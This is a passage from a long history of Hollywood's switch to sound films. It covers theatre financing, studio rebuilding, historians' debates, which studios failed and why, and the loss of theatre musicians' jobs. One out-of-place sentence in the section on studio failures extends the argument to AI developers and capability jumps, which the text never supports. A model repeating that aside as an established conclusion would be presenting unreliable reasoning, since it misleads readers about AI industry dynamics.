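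The exhibitors with the least money depended most on credit. In March 1931, *Film Daily* reported that Western Electric and ERPI were turning down about 65% of proposed theatre installations as bad risks. Many small exhibitors had waited for prices to fall, but by the time prices fell, suppliers no longer trusted them to pay.

Audience demand had given the studios a reason to borrow. *The Jazz Singer* earned Warner Bros. around $2 million by the end of 1931, nearly five times its cost, though that total includes the silent version and a re-release. It was not the biggest hit of its season. *Enticing the Audience* argues that the film impressed the other studios mainly after it opened nationally in January 1928, when theatre managers reported that audiences were choosing it over silent films.

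The more persuasive evidence came after the majors had signed. Warner Bros. released *Lights of New York*, a very cheap film, in summer, usually the worst time of the year, and it became a surprise hit. *The Singing Fool*, Al Jolson's second feature, followed in September. *The Uncertainty of Sound* treats its success as the point when it became clear that sound would last, and the other studios then added all-talking features to their plans. *The Birth of the Talkies* repeats an estimate that theatres did 30% more business in 1929 than in 1928.

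Some of that increase must have come from general prosperity, since 1929 was a boom year until October. Comparing theatres with and without sound gives better evidence, because both groups faced the same economy, but it is imperfect because larger and better placed theatres tended to install sound first. But the Clayton's manager thought he needed sound to compete even though his theatre was successful and its profits were rising.

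Silent films remained valuable for longer than the box-office stories suggest. Warner Bros. had 4,283 customers for its silent films in the 1928–29 season, mostly in towns of fewer than 10,000 people. Harvard Business Reports records that in December 1928 Universal, which sold heavily to small theatres, still earned more in rentals from unwired theatres at home and abroad than from wired ones. In a case from after April 1929, it estimates that wired theatres made up about 75% of another company's market by revenue. The two companies had different customers, so the figures do not measure a trend, but they explain why one studio could see silent films as its main business while another saw them as a sideline.

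### Rebuilding the studios

The studios had fewer buildings to convert than the theatre chains did, but each needed more changes. In February 1927, Warner Bros. spent $1.6 million rebuilding the old Vitagraph studio in Hollywood for sound. *Inaudible Technology*, Crafton's chapter on studio equipment, explains that a sound stage needed thick construction to keep out street noise and a booth where a recordist mixed the signals from the microphones. Cables carried the result to recording machines in another room or another building. ERPI supervised some of the construction, and the Austin Company, which specialised in acoustics, designed stages for MGM and Columbia. By the end of 1928, the studios were using 100 disc recorders and 60 film recorders.

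Cameras took longer to fix. The standard studio model, made by Bell and Howell, used a steel pin that held the picture very steady but clattered loudly. Studios switched to a quieter camera from the Mitchell Company and replaced its steel springs with leather belts and its metal gears with fibre ones. They also enlarged the film magazine from 400 feet to 1,000 feet so that a single shot could last a whole reel. Western Electric's microphones still picked up the mechanism, so studios kept the cameras in soundproof booths. Studio workshops then designed padded covers that allowed cameras to be used outside the booths, including a 37-pound cover from Warner Bros. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences was still working on a common standard for silent cameras in March 1931.

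Studios also needed people with the skills to make sound films. They hired writers and actors from the theatre, and engineers from ERPI came to service the equipment and advise on its use. The Academy ran "sound schools" to train existing staff, and 550 people attended the first. Technicians moved freely between studios and shared what they learned, so a method that worked at one company soon reached the others. One such method came from a sound engineer at MGM, who had dancers in *The Broadway Melody* (1929) perform to a recording made beforehand so that the microphone no longer limited the camera.

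Studios rebuilt partly for reasons other than sound. They were already replacing their arc lamps with incandescent ones, which used at least a third less electricity, and some finished before they installed any sound equipment. They had also begun to adopt a new film stock that responded to more colours of light. Technicians could have cured the hiss of arc lamps with an extra electrical component, though that hiss is usually given as the reason sound forced studios to change lamps. Comparing a studio of 1926 with one of 1931 would therefore overstate the cost of converting to sound.

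### How historians explain the speed

The popular account attributes the change to desperation and luck. In 1939, the historian Lewis Jacobs called Vitaphone an attempt by Warner Bros. to ward off bankruptcy, and later writers embellished the story. McGraw Hill's *Notes and Queries*, the notes to a film history textbook, cites a 1957 book that attributed Sam Warner's death to the strain of racing to save the company.

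Gomery's research in the 1970s undid much of that story. He argued that Warner's debts came from a planned expansion and that the majors' long wait and joint signing were calculated. The opening chapter of his later book on the subject is titled "A Preview: Order and Profit, Not Chaos". The Five-Cornered Agreement and ERPI's uniform licences support him. UCLA, drawing on his work, reports that every major studio was supplying both silent and sound versions by the 1929–30 season. This also supports him, because a panicking industry would hardly have taken such care to keep its old customers.

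Crafton doubts that events followed the studios' plan, and writes in *The Great Ninety Per Cent* that the transition was "more like an experiment that produced unexpected results". Before 1928, nobody in the industry expected sound to end silent films. Many executives imagined two lasting kinds of cinema, talking versions of stage plays and silent comedies. They expected the part-talkie, a mostly silent film with a few scenes of dialogue, to be a product in its own right. In December 1928, Jack Warner told *Variety* that the ideal film was three-quarters talking and one-quarter silent.

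Hedging made sense while nobody knew what the public wanted. A studio could sell one film to theatres with and without sound equipment by replacing the speech with title cards for the silent version. But Universal found that a sound film shown silent was worse than one made as a silent film, and Harvard Business Reports adds that the company expected to pay more for a picture that was good in both forms. Audiences disliked films that alternated between speech and silence. Paramount's theatre chain had to label its films as part-talking, all-talking or synchronized because customers who saw a sound film advertised expected dialogue. *The Big Hedge* concludes that the pressure to abandon these compromises came from outside the studios, since the studios could have gone on making them.

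The studios also misjudged how long they would need to release soundtracks on disc. Early in 1929, Paramount, MGM and United Artists announced they would stop doing so, but all three had gone back to discs by the end of the year. Every theatre ERPI had wired before 1929 could play discs, and most of the cheap systems that smaller suppliers sold to independent theatres could play only discs. Small exhibitors were unwilling to write off new equipment so soon, and 3,500 theatres still could not play sound-on-film in March 1932.

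Buscombe (1978), in *Sound and color*, raised a different objection to Gomery. Gomery had claimed that the economic theory of innovation could explain the coming of sound. The theory came largely from the economist Edwin Mansfield, who listed four influences on how fast an innovation spreads:

- how large its economic advantage is over the old method
- how uncertain people are about it at first
- how much they must commit in order to try it
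- how quickly the uncertainty falls

Buscombe agreed that these factors fitted the spread of sound. Installation was expensive and the early doubts were serious, but good box-office results quickly removed them. He thought the theory failed to explain who went first. Mansfield's data from several industries showed only that firms tended to innovate sooner if they were large or expected high profits, but Warner Bros., which went first, was one of the smaller studios. Gomery had to explain its lead by the foresight of Waddill Catchings, the banker who planned its expansion, and Buscombe saw this as another version of great-man history.

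His own explanation began with the major studios' dependence on each other's theatres, which kept them from competing on price. They could gain a decisive advantage only through a new kind of product, which could give its inventor a monopoly until the others caught up. This argument assumed that the studios had little room to cut their costs, which he admitted he could not prove. He argued that economics could explain why companies looked for new products, but not why the public wanted sound films. He explained that demand by the kind of realism audiences expected from a story on film.

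Buscombe's criticism weakens Gomery's account of how sound began more than his account of how it spread. Gomery and Crafton disagree less about the spread than their language suggests. The studios could convert quickly once they wanted to because they had planned jointly, and they converted so completely because their hedges failed. Neither explains why audiences wanted sound. *Exhibition* quotes the film historian Alan Williams, who called it "one of the great mysteries" that audiences took to talkies so suddenly after showing no sign of dissatisfaction.

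### Ranking the causes

One way to rank the causes is to ask how much longer the change would have taken without each of them. The order below is a judgement about the industry as a whole, beginning with what did most to make the change fast:

1. Audience demand. In 1927, theatres could buy working equipment and some were removing it. A year later, Western Electric could not keep up with the orders, and the main difference was that the public had begun to choose talking films.
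2. A large supplier from outside the industry. Western Electric already had the amplifiers, a factory and engineers from the telephone business. Warner Bros. could not have equipped the country's theatres, and RCA was many months behind.
3. Competing equipment that could play the same films. This had little effect on the studios, but without it thousands of theatres would have waited longer or never converted.
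4. Easy credit. High profits could have paid for much of the studios' conversion, though more slowly. Small theatres had no such cushion.
5. The joint signing on equal terms. It brought the large studios in at about the same time, but competition would probably have forced them to follow one another within a season or two.

The obstacles, starting with the most serious, were:

1. The cost to small theatres. It kept thousands of them silent after equipment had become plentiful, and the loss of credit after 1929 made it worse.
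2. The shortage of equipment and installers. This held theatres back by six months or more in 1928, then eased as ERPI sped up and competitors entered the market.
3. The income still coming from silent films. It gave studios a reason to keep making two versions, and existing bookings tied up theatres for months ahead.
4. The Five-Cornered Agreement. Almost fifteen months passed between the agreement and the signing, but demand was weak for much of that time and ERPI was not ready to supply everyone, so the true delay was probably much shorter.
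5. The dispute over interchangeable equipment. It discouraged buyers for several months in 1928, when factories had more orders than they could fill anyway.

The order would be different for the studios alone. They needed far fewer machines than the theatres and could raise money more easily, so their pace depended mainly on when they became convinced that silent films had no future. Most came to believe this during 1929, a year or more after paying for the right to make talking films.

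## Working out which studios failed because of sound

Studios that adopted sound late did no worse, on the whole, than those that adopted it first. Warner Bros. and Fox, the two pioneers, both made heavy losses in the early 1930s, while Loew's, the parent of MGM, which adopted sound late, made a profit every year. This is evidence against the popular belief that sound ruined the studios that hesitated, and against any claim based on that belief that a capability jump would ruin established AI developers.

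A film company could fail by closing, by selling itself in distress, or by entering receivership, in which a court puts someone else in charge of a company that cannot pay its debts. But the studios that entered receivership in 1933 kept releasing films while the courts dealt with their creditors.

The table below lists eleven companies in the order they introduced sound or signed a licence for it. Most of the results come from *Boom to Bust* and *Surviving the Great Depression*, a history of the studios in the 1930s. Several 1933 figures come from *Evidence study no. 25 of the motion picture industry*. The last column is a judgement.

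| Company | Adopted sound | Result by 1930 | Result by 1933 | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner Bros. | 1926 | $7.1m profit | $6.3m loss, no receivership | Debt from acquisitions, then the Depression |
| Fox | 1927 | $10.3m profit, but its founder had lost control | Theatre division bankrupt; $1.4m profit overall | Short-term loans for buying Loew's |
| Paramount | May 1928 | $18.4m profit | Bankrupt | Debt from buying theatres |
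| Loew's/MGM | May 1928 | $14.6m profit | $4.0m profit | Few theatres and popular films |
| United Artists | May 1928 | $0.4m profit | Recovering from a loss in 1932 | Too few films to distribute |
| First National | July 1928 | Part of Warner Bros. | Part of Warner Bros. | Feuding owners and a rich buyer |
| Universal | July 1928 | $2.0m loss | $1.0m loss, theatres in receivership | Shortage of cash and expensive films |
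| Pathé | August 1928 | In financial trouble | Part of RKO | Lack of stars and money |
| Columbia | September 1928 | $1.0m profit | $0.7m profit | Little debt and no theatres |
| RKO | November 1928, when founded | $3.4m profit | In receivership | Expensive theatres and weak films |
| Tiffany | By end of 1928 | Several films had failed | Closed in 1932 | Poor distribution and unsuccessful films |

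The sources disagree about the size of some losses. *Surviving the Great Depression* puts Paramount's 1932 loss at $21 million and *Evidence study no. 25* puts it at $13.6 million, but the overall picture is the same with either figure.

### Warner Bros. before and after Vitaphone

The story that Warner Bros. gambled on sound to escape bankruptcy has some basis. The Film Daily records a deficit of $1.2 million for the year to August 1927, a large amount for a company with total assets of $15.8 million a year later. The brothers probably had reason to be "financially worried", as Deems Taylor described them in 1943 (quoted in *The Uncertainty of Sound*).

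Warner Bros. was losing money because it was expanding. *Warner Bros. Introduces Talking Motion Pictures* (Gomery, 2023) describes the studio in 1924 as "prosperous, albeit small". That year, Harry Warner won the backing of the investment bank Goldman, Sachs. Buying Vitagraph in 1925 doubled the studio's production capacity before the Warner brothers had considered sound. A studio close to bankruptcy would have struggled to raise money for such purchases, though a bank's support does not prove that the plan was safe.

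The plan then succeeded far beyond expectations. Warner Bros.' reported profit rose by 744%, from $2.0 million in the year to August 1928 to $17.3 million in the year to August 1929. This overstates how much sound added to the original company's profit, because the total includes $2.8 million that newly acquired businesses had earned before Warner Bros. bought them. Without that money, profit was $14.5 million, a rise of about 610%, but this still includes what those businesses earned after the purchases.

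Warner Bros. used its profits and new credit to keep buying other businesses. In September 1928 it arranged to take over the Stanley chain of about 270 theatres. It also bought First National, several music publishers and, in 1930, the Brunswick record and radio business for $11 million. It signed up for 56 Technicolor films, hoping colour would give it another lead over its competitors. Its total assets grew more than tenfold to $167 million in the year to August 1929, and exceeded $230 million in 1930.

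By then it also owed $113 million. Audiences had tired of musicals, in which the studio had invested heavily, and its earnings in the first quarter of 1930 were 55% lower than a year earlier. Some shareholders accused the management of incompetence and sued to put the company into receivership. Harry Warner fought them off and raised $17 million by selling new shares.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Golden Years*, Warner lost $7.9 million in 1931, $14.1 million in 1932, $6.3 million in 1933 and $2.5 million in 1934. These losses totaled $30.8 million, more than the $23.6 million it had earned from 1928 to 1930. Warner sold or closed more than half of its theatres, cut wages and made films on the lowest budgets of any major studio. It finished paying off its debt in 1943. Despite the losses, sound had permanently moved Warner from a small studio into the industry's top rank.

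### How William Fox lost his company

William Fox had adopted sound early and was making good money from it when he bought a controlling interest in Loew's in February 1929. He paid $28 million, most of it borrowed from AT&T and the investment firm Halsey, Stuart. He also bought the Gaumont chain of about 300 British theatres, for which he still owed $6 million.

Much of this debt was short-term, and he needed to replace it with longer-term loans before it fell due. In July 1929 he was seriously injured in a car accident and recovered slowly. The stock market crashed in October, before he had refinanced, and investors were no longer eager to buy film companies' securities. In November the Justice Department sued him for creating an illegal monopoly. *Boom to Bust* reports that $45 million in loans was then due within sixty days.

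Two groups of bankers fought over the company in several courts at once. In April 1930 Fox sold all his shares to a syndicate led by General Theatres Equipment, whose president, Harley Clarke, took over the studio. A federal court ruled in 1931 that the purchase of Loew's was illegal. Some historians have assumed that the government sued as a favour to MGM's Louis B. Mayer, who was a friend of President Hoover, but nobody has proved it.

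The studio did well throughout this fight, and its founder lost control in a year when operating profits rose. The Motion Picture Almanac gives Fox Film a profit of $10.3 million in 1930, before a one-off expense, compared with $9.5 million in 1929. The company spent $2 million on thirteen buildings at its new sound studio in the summer of 1929, and its talking newsreel lost about $3 million between 1926 and 1931. These costs of sound were small beside the $45 million in loans.

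Sound did contribute indirectly. AT&T, whose subsidiary ERPI supplied Fox's sound equipment, had lent him $15 million towards the Loew's purchase. ERPI's president, John Otterson, led the opposition to Fox's rescue plan. Fox accused the telephone company of trying to monopolise talking pictures. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but owing so much to his main supplier did leave him vulnerable.

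Losses came later, as the Depression deepened. Clarke, who had made his career in gas and electricity, tried to run the studio like a utility and left after a year. A former bank chairman replaced him, and the theatre division went bankrupt. The company recovered under Sidney Kent, who had run distribution at Paramount, and merged with the production company Twentieth Century in 1935.

### Why MGM could afford to wait

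Nicholas Schenck, the head of Loew's, complained in December 1928 that "the novelty of sound has upset all reason". MGM's first all-talking film, *The Broadway Melody*, did not open until February 1929, and the studio was still making silent films that autumn.

Its parent, Loew's, still did very well. The Film Daily gives its earnings as $6.7 million in 1927, $8.6 million in 1928 and $14.1 million in 1929. Profits reached $14.6 million in 1930 and fell to about $4 million in 1933, but the company never made a loss.

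Loew's was late only in making sound films. Its theatre chain was among the first to be fully equipped for sound, so it could earn money from other studios' talkies while its studio, MGM, took its time. In 1930, MGM's film rentals brought in $5.9 million, only about 40% of the group's profit. MGM also had some early success with silent films to which it added sound, such as *White Shadows in the South Seas*.

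The company had been careful with money as well. It spent about $1 million on its two new sound stages and kept to about 125 good theatres while Paramount built up a chain of 1,500. MGM also made nine of the 24 films on *Variety*'s lists of top earners from 1930 to 1933.

Waiting may have cost MGM money in the first season. Warner Bros. earned an average of $973,000 per feature in 1928–29, compared with $808,000 for MGM, although MGM had been the stronger studio before. MGM still committed to sound in May 1928, when it signed its licence with the other large studios, and it began building soon afterwards. Its example shows that an established company could safely be several months behind, but not that it could have stayed out of sound altogether.

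### RKO, a studio made for sound

RCA formed RKO in November 1928 to have a studio that would use its sound equipment and theatres that would install it. David Sarnoff, who ran RCA's film-sound business, became RKO's first chairman.

In RKO's first year, 21 of its 30 releases were profitable. Time's *The New Pictures* (1931) gives profits of $1.7 million for 1929 and $3.4 million for 1930. But in the 1930–31 season, 19 of its 34 films lost money. Time said that the productions were clumsy and that the studio kept making musicals after its competitors had stopped. RKO's net profit for the first nine months of 1931 was $622.

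RKO finished the year with a loss of $5.7 million. Attendance at its theatres had fallen by 40%, and it was still paying for chains it had bought at boom prices. RCA forced a reorganisation in November 1931 that raised its own stake from 22% to 60%. RKO entered receivership in January 1933 and stayed there for seven years.

RKO was founded to exploit sound, so late adoption cannot explain its failure. It had the new equipment, the backing of a large electrical company and a national chain of theatres, but it still had to make films that people wanted to see and keep its debts to what it could repay.

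### The studios that disappeared and the ones that struggled

Gomery found that no major company toppled during the change to sound. This is accurate if toppling means collapse, but it excludes two well-known companies that lost their independence.

First National had begun as an association of theatre owners, and by 1928 competing theatre chains were breaking it up. Warner Bros. paid $3.8 million for a controlling interest that year. After the Crash, Warner bought another 36% from William Fox, who badly needed the cash. Profits from Vitaphone helped Warner buy First National, but adopting sound late had not ruined the company.

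Pathé was a weaker company and sold itself in distress. It had converted quickly to all-talking films but lacked popular stars. In December 1929 a spark from a lamp ignited the soundproofing at its rented New York stage, and the fire killed eleven people. In January 1931 its shareholders had to choose between receivership and RKO's offer of $5 million in cash and notes. Joseph Kennedy, Pathé's chairman, told them he had already approached Howard Hughes, United Artists and Paramount without success.

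Paramount, a much larger company, had bought some of its theatres with its own shares and guaranteed to buy the shares back at $80 each. The guarantee looked harmless while the price was in the seventies. When the guarantees came due, the shares were selling below $50, credit was scarce and the theatres were losing customers. Paramount went bankrupt in 1933. Years later, when attendance had recovered, Time's *Paramount Is Paramount Again* reported that those theatres were the company's most profitable asset. This suggests that Paramount failed more because it had borrowed too much to buy the theatres, and at a bad time, than because they were worthless.

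Universal is the best evidence that sound harmed an established studio. It could not afford to equip its chain of more than 300 small theatres for sound and sold most of them. It went from a profit of $491,000 in 1929 to a loss of $2.0 million in 1930, and the remaining theatres entered receivership in 1933. But sound was only part of the trouble, because Universal had also started making more expensive films just as the economy weakened. *Boom to Bust* blames the studio's losses on those budgets. Carl Laemmle, its founder, lost the company in 1936, when a lender used an option to buy it.

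The other two smaller majors, United Artists and Columbia, avoided receivership. Joseph Schenck, the head of United Artists, predicted in the summer of 1928 that talking pictures would last four or five months. The company survived his mistake because it distributed films for independent producers and had no theatre chain to support, but it never regained its former influence. Columbia sold shares to the public in March 1929, partly to pay for sound. It owned no theatres, owed little and remained profitable.

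### What happened to the smallest producers

Paul Seale, whose research *Boom to Bust* summarises, found that small producers' output rose in 1928–29, even though they had the least money to spend on new equipment and so should have been the most vulnerable. *Variety* reported 342 independent features for the season, the most in eight years.

These companies could rent sound stages instead of building them. Competition among owners of unlicensed equipment brought the price down to as little as $150 a day. Film-processing laboratories gave producers credit in return for their business. Talking films also tended to have smaller casts, so a small producer could afford better actors.

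*A Squalid-Looking Place* (Read, 2010), a study of low-budget film companies, suggests the period was harder. Seven small producers closed in 1928 and 1929 (Chadwick, Excellent, Trinity, Goodwill, Davis, Peerless and Sterling), and Anchor and Aywon followed in 1930. Read also quotes *Variety*'s warning that some producers would make two or three films and then wait for money to finish the rest. The figure of 342 may therefore include films that producers planned but never completed. The article's independents also included FBO and Columbia, which were much larger than most.

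Several of the survivors kept making silent films. In 1929, Rayart's owner split it into one company for silent westerns and another for talkies. The westerns sold so well that even the Loew's and Paramount theatre chains booked some. Three new companies entered the same market as older producers left it.

The cost of sound probably helped close some of the nine companies, but they faced other difficulties at the same time. The majors' theatre chains were taking over independent theatres, where small producers had found most of their customers, and many theatres were dropping double features, which had given cheap films a place on the programme. Read treats all of these as threats, and the evidence does not show which one closed any particular company.

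Tiffany lasted longer than most. Its early sound films had some success but were expensive, and several of its 1930 releases failed. It turned to cheap westerns and closed in 1932. Seale thought the cost of sound was "hardly the only determinant" of failures like this one. In 1933, ERPI took over the Christie and Educational studios because they could not pay their licence fees. This is the clearest link between sound and financial trouble, though the Depression was at its worst by then.

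### The pioneers lose their technical lead

In 1929, Warner Bros. promised to keep recording only on discs until something better came along. Around the end of that year, its engineers began copying the discs onto film to edit the sound, then copying the edited sound back onto discs for theatres. The studio stopped recording on disc in 1931 but continued to supply discs to theatres that needed them.

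In December 1930 its old partner, ERPI, had introduced a way of recording that removed much of the background hiss. It worked only with sound-on-film, which made discs even less attractive.

ERPI's own lead did not last much longer. Its sales of theatre equipment fell by 12% in 1930, and RCA's film-sound business grew strongly the following year, helped by sales abroad. ERPI had relied on long contracts and compulsory service charges. As its income fell, it tried to collect royalties on trailers and silent versions, but the studios refused to pay. It gave up compulsory servicing in 1933. *Battle of the Giants* counts 22 lawsuits against ERPI, with claims totalling $175 million. Most were settled. Warner Bros. alone received $4 million in cash and $2.1 million in credits in 1934.

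Most of the major studios then moved to RCA. When Warner Bros. converted its Burbank stages in 1936, only Paramount, MGM and United Artists remained with ERPI. Western Electric shut down ERPI's operations in 1937 but kept collecting royalties on its patents and contracts. ERPI had lost most of its large studios eight years before their contracts were due to end.

### Separating sound from debt and the Depression

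The timing of the industry's losses is one reason to doubt that the cost of sound caused them. According to tax figures in *Evidence study no. 25*, the industry's net profit rose from $8.0 million in 1927 to $44.4 million in 1929. It was still $40.3 million in 1930, by which time the studios had paid for most of their new equipment. The industry then lost $8.7 million in 1931 and $30.2 million in 1932. If the cost of converting to sound had caused these losses, they should have come sooner.

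The Depression fits the dates much better. *Surviving the Great Depression* puts weekly attendance at 80 million in 1930 and 55 million in 1932, while the average ticket price fell from 30 cents to 20. These figures imply that weekly takings fell from $24 million to $11 million. A 1940 Gallup poll suggested that the attendance figures may be much too high, but income clearly collapsed.

The Depression alone does not explain why some studios suffered so much more than others. Debt is a far better predictor of how they fared than the date they adopted sound. The four companies that went into receivership or bankruptcy (RKO, Paramount, Fox and Universal) all owned theatre chains. Columbia and United Artists did not, and Loew's had held back from buying hundreds more theatres. Warner Bros., which had a large chain and heavy debts, only just avoided the same fate. The failures occurred in the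 companies' theatre businesses, while production and distribution kept going. Eight companies are too few to prove a rule, and good films also helped Loew's.

The cost of sound was also small compared with the cost of buying theatres. If Paramount had equipped all 1,500 of its theatres at ERPI's original price of $12,000, it would have spent $18 million, about the same as its profit for 1930. Equipping its largest theatres may have cost more, and later installations may have cost less. This was a serious expense, but a company with Paramount's earnings could afford it. *Evidence study no. 25* lists several explanations for the industry's losses, including too many seats, overpriced buildings, mismanagement, excessive pay and the Depression, but sound is not among them.

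Sound may still have made the studios more vulnerable. The success of the talkies persuaded investors to lend, and the studios spent much of the money on theatres. Without sound, Warner Bros. could not have bought Stanley and First National, RKO would not have existed, and Fox might have found it harder to borrow to buy Loew's. But Paramount had been buying theatres since 1919, and companies in many other industries borrowed too much in the 1920s. Nobody can say how much less the studios would have owed if films had stayed silent.

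Sources also disagree about how much sound added to the cost of making each film. *Surviving the Great Depression* says that production costs more than doubled. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *Boom to Bust*, claimed in 1930 that a talking film cost no more than a silent one and often less, because it needed more careful planning and less work on location. If costs had doubled, the studios would have had less room to cut prices when audiences shrank.

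Sound made foreign sales more difficult. A studio could translate a silent film's title cards for every foreign market for $10,000, but in 1930 each foreign-language version of a sound film cost at least $70,000. Foreign markets supplied 30% to 50% of a film's income before 1930, and their share fell to around 20% during the Depression. Dubbing later solved most of the problem, but for a few years sound reduced the foreign income that might have helped the studios through the slump at home.

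The most likely explanation is that borrowing made the large companies fragile and the Depression then exposed that weakness. Sound contributed mainly by making it easy for them to borrow. Sound seems to have directly caused failures only among some of the smallest producers, and perhaps in part at Universal.

### Five large companies and three smaller ones

By the early 1930s, eight companies dominated American film in what Gomery calls a "tight oligopoly". Paramount, Loew's, Fox, Warner Bros. and RKO, known as the Big Five, owned important theatre chains. Universal, Columbia and United Artists, the Little Three, depended on the Big Five's theatres for their best bookings.

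In the spring of 1931 the studios owned only 11% of the country's theatres, but these included many of the large city theatres where films opened. They booked one another's films and made independent theatres wait weeks or months for them. They also sold films in blocks, often a whole season at a time, so an independent manager had to take the bad ones to get the good ones. These practices guaranteed the majors an outlet for nearly everything they made.

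This system existed before sound, which strengthened it. The largest companies had been buying theatres for years, and small producers were already losing access to theatres. Sound mainly changed which companies were at the top. Two of the Big Five, Warner Bros. and RKO, owed their places to sound. First National, a leading company in 1927, survived mainly as a brand name.

Some writers later claimed that sound had also given Wall Street control of the studios. Lewis Jacobs wrote that the Morgan and Rockefeller banking interests owned the industry, either through its sound equipment or its finances. Gomery (1980), in *Rethinking U.S. Film History*, traced this argument back through two British writers and the American researcher Anna Rochester to Lenin's theory of capitalism, and found that it explained 1930s Hollywood poorly. Bankers and utility executives did take charge of several studios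 during the Depression, but they were bad at choosing films. Otterson left ERPI to head Paramount in 1935 and introduced so many accounting procedures and personnel forms that morale collapsed. Within about a year, the board replaced him with Barney Balaban, who had spent his career running theatres.

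## Counting the workers who were displaced

No large studio closed because of sound, but about half of the musicians in American theatres lost their jobs within two years. Studios could buy new equipment and skills, but cinema pianists had little to offer except live accompaniment, which recorded soundtracks replaced.

### How many musicians lost their jobs

The standard estimate comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics article (August 1931), which based it on a union tax. The American Federation of Musicians required its working members to pay 2% of their earnings into a defence fund, and its treasurer reported how many theatre musicians had paid. The number fell from 19,780 in the financial year 1928–29 to 13,860 in 1929–30 and 9,795 in 1930–31.

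The Bureau gave the total loss as 9,885, and *The Birth of the Talkies* repeats that number, but the subtraction gives 9,985. Either figure is about half of the 1928–29 total. The union's New York branch reported a similar fall, from 3,200 theatre musicians in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

Counting taxpayers was much more reliable than the guesses made at the time. In May 1929, TIME's *Music* (1929) reported that sound had put 35,000 musicians out of work, but only about 22,000 had been playing in cinema pits in 1926, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in Allegro, the magazine of the union's New York branch. That autumn, the union's president, Joseph Weber, told TIME that 10,000 were jobless, while the trade paper Exhibitors Herald-World (1929) put the number at 5,000.

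The tax figures probably understate the loss. They exclude musicians outside the union, and *Labor Troubles*, Crafton's chapter on the workforce, notes that most small-town players did not belong to a union. They also begin in 1928–29, after some theatres had dismissed their orchestras. A musician who worked for a few weeks and then lost the job may still have counted as a taxpayer that year.

The Depression makes it harder to establish why the musicians lost their jobs. As attendance fell, theatre managers cut their vaudeville acts first, and the musicians who accompanied those acts lost their jobs too. But thousands of musicians had already lost their jobs by the Crash, even on the lowest estimate for that autumn. Even if the Depression caused all of the second year's loss, the first year's loss of 5,920 would still be 30% of the original total.

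A second study, published that November by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), tried to separate the two causes by looking at Washington, D.C., which the Bureau believed the Depression had affected less than any other city of its size. All of the city's cinemas had sound by mid-1930. The theatres for white audiences had employed 178 musicians, including eight relief players, and dismissed 108 of them, about 60%. Those for Black audiences dismissed 21 of their 23 musicians.

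Washington therefore lost a larger share of its theatre musicians than the country as a whole, even though its slump was milder. This is good evidence that sound was the main cause of the losses, especially as about 40% of the country's theatres were still unwired at the start of 1931. It isn't conclusive, because Washington's theatre owners negotiated the cuts a year after the Crash, when they had other reasons to save money.

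The losses also varied greatly between theatres. Washington's three largest, which still had stage shows, reduced their orchestras from 78 musicians to 61. Five other large downtown cinemas, which showed only films, cut their musicians from 58 to 8, all organists. The smallest neighbourhood cinemas kept no musicians.

### Where the musicians went

The Bureau traced what had become of 101 white musicians in Washington about a year after they lost their jobs.

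| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No job, but supported by family | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Only 30 of the displaced musicians were still earning money from music in the city. One organist who had made $62 a week became chief usher at the theatre for $10, plus $15 for handling its advertising, and later found a $40 job as an assistant manager elsewhere. Another musician who had been studying law started work as a lawyer within a week. The Bureau's investigator visited about 50 homes and found only two or three cases of dire need, but most of the musicians were unhappy with their new circumstances and hoped to return to playing.

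Radio was the most promising alternative. One Washington station paid local musicians $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931, more than four times what it had paid in all of 1930. But the 81 musicians it used during four weeks of April earned an average of $63 each over those four weeks, less than a theatre musician made in one week. Some of them may have had other jobs already.

Weber estimated that 500 to 600 musicians nationwide made a living from radio. Film studios paid $350 to $600 a week, far more than theatres, but TIME reported that they needed only 150 to 175 players in an average week. By 1930 Weber put the number of studio musicians at about 250. Radio and the studios together thus supported fewer than 900 musicians, compared with the 10,000 lost theatre jobs.

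### The union's campaign against recorded music

The musicians began with strikes and won some of the early ones. In St. Louis in 1927, the union secured seven weeks' full pay for orchestras that did not play. Under a settlement in March 1928, one of the city's theatres kept seven musicians on a full week's wages to play for two or three minutes between films. Strikes followed that summer in Des Moines and Omaha, and 700 musicians picketed in Chicago in September.

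These victories cost the owners little, because they were saving so much by dismissing musicians. TIME calculated that an orchestra of 15 cost $46,800 a year in wages, while sound equipment for even a very large theatre cost at most $15,500. The weekly saving of $900 was close to the extra running costs that the manager of the Clayton had listed. By August 1928, the union had renegotiated half of its 300 contracts, and most of the new ones kept the old wages but allowed smaller orchestras.

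In October 1929 the union bought space in about 600 newspapers for an advertisement showing a robot plucking a harp while a dog howled beside it. From early 1930, readers could cut out a form to join the Music Defense League, and the union announced that 1,785,229 people had done so in sixty days. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) counts 40 advertisements by the end of 1931, at an estimated cost of $1.1 million. The union paid for the campaign with the same 2% tax that gave the Bureau its figures, so the number of people funding it fell sharply while it was running.

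In a 1931 interview reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, Weber still predicted that "the public will tire of mechanical music". But joining the League was free and did not commit members to avoiding the talkies. Exhibitors Herald-World printed the industry's answer, that recording brought better players to more people. That was probably true for someone whose local cinema had employed a mediocre pianist.

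Black Gate argues that the union would have done better to share its first $500,000 among the 5,000 members who had lost their jobs. Each would have received $100, less than two weeks' pay at the $60 a week that TIME gives as the average. That would not have been enough to get many musicians into a new occupation.

The more basic problem was that a theatre could show a sound film without musicians. A projectionists' strike would have closed it, and the two unions had agreed to support each other's strikes, but the projectionists were benefiting from sound. The musicians were also divided. The Los Angeles branch expected to gain from studio work, and one of its officials called talking pictures an eventual "boon to musicians".

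The New York branch tried again in 1936, when it picketed cinemas across the city and called for a boycott of those without live music. At the union's national convention in June 1937, the branch proposed action against the studios and a ban on recording. The convention rejected both, and the branch ended its strike on 8 July, by which time cinemas had operated without orchestras for most of a decade.

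### Actors' careers

Film actors also had reason to worry. The actor Adolphe Menjou recalled in his memoir, *It took nine tailors* (1948), that people all over Hollywood were asking whether they could talk, and that they could find out only by taking a voice test. Later accounts turned the silent star ruined by a squeaky voice into a legend.

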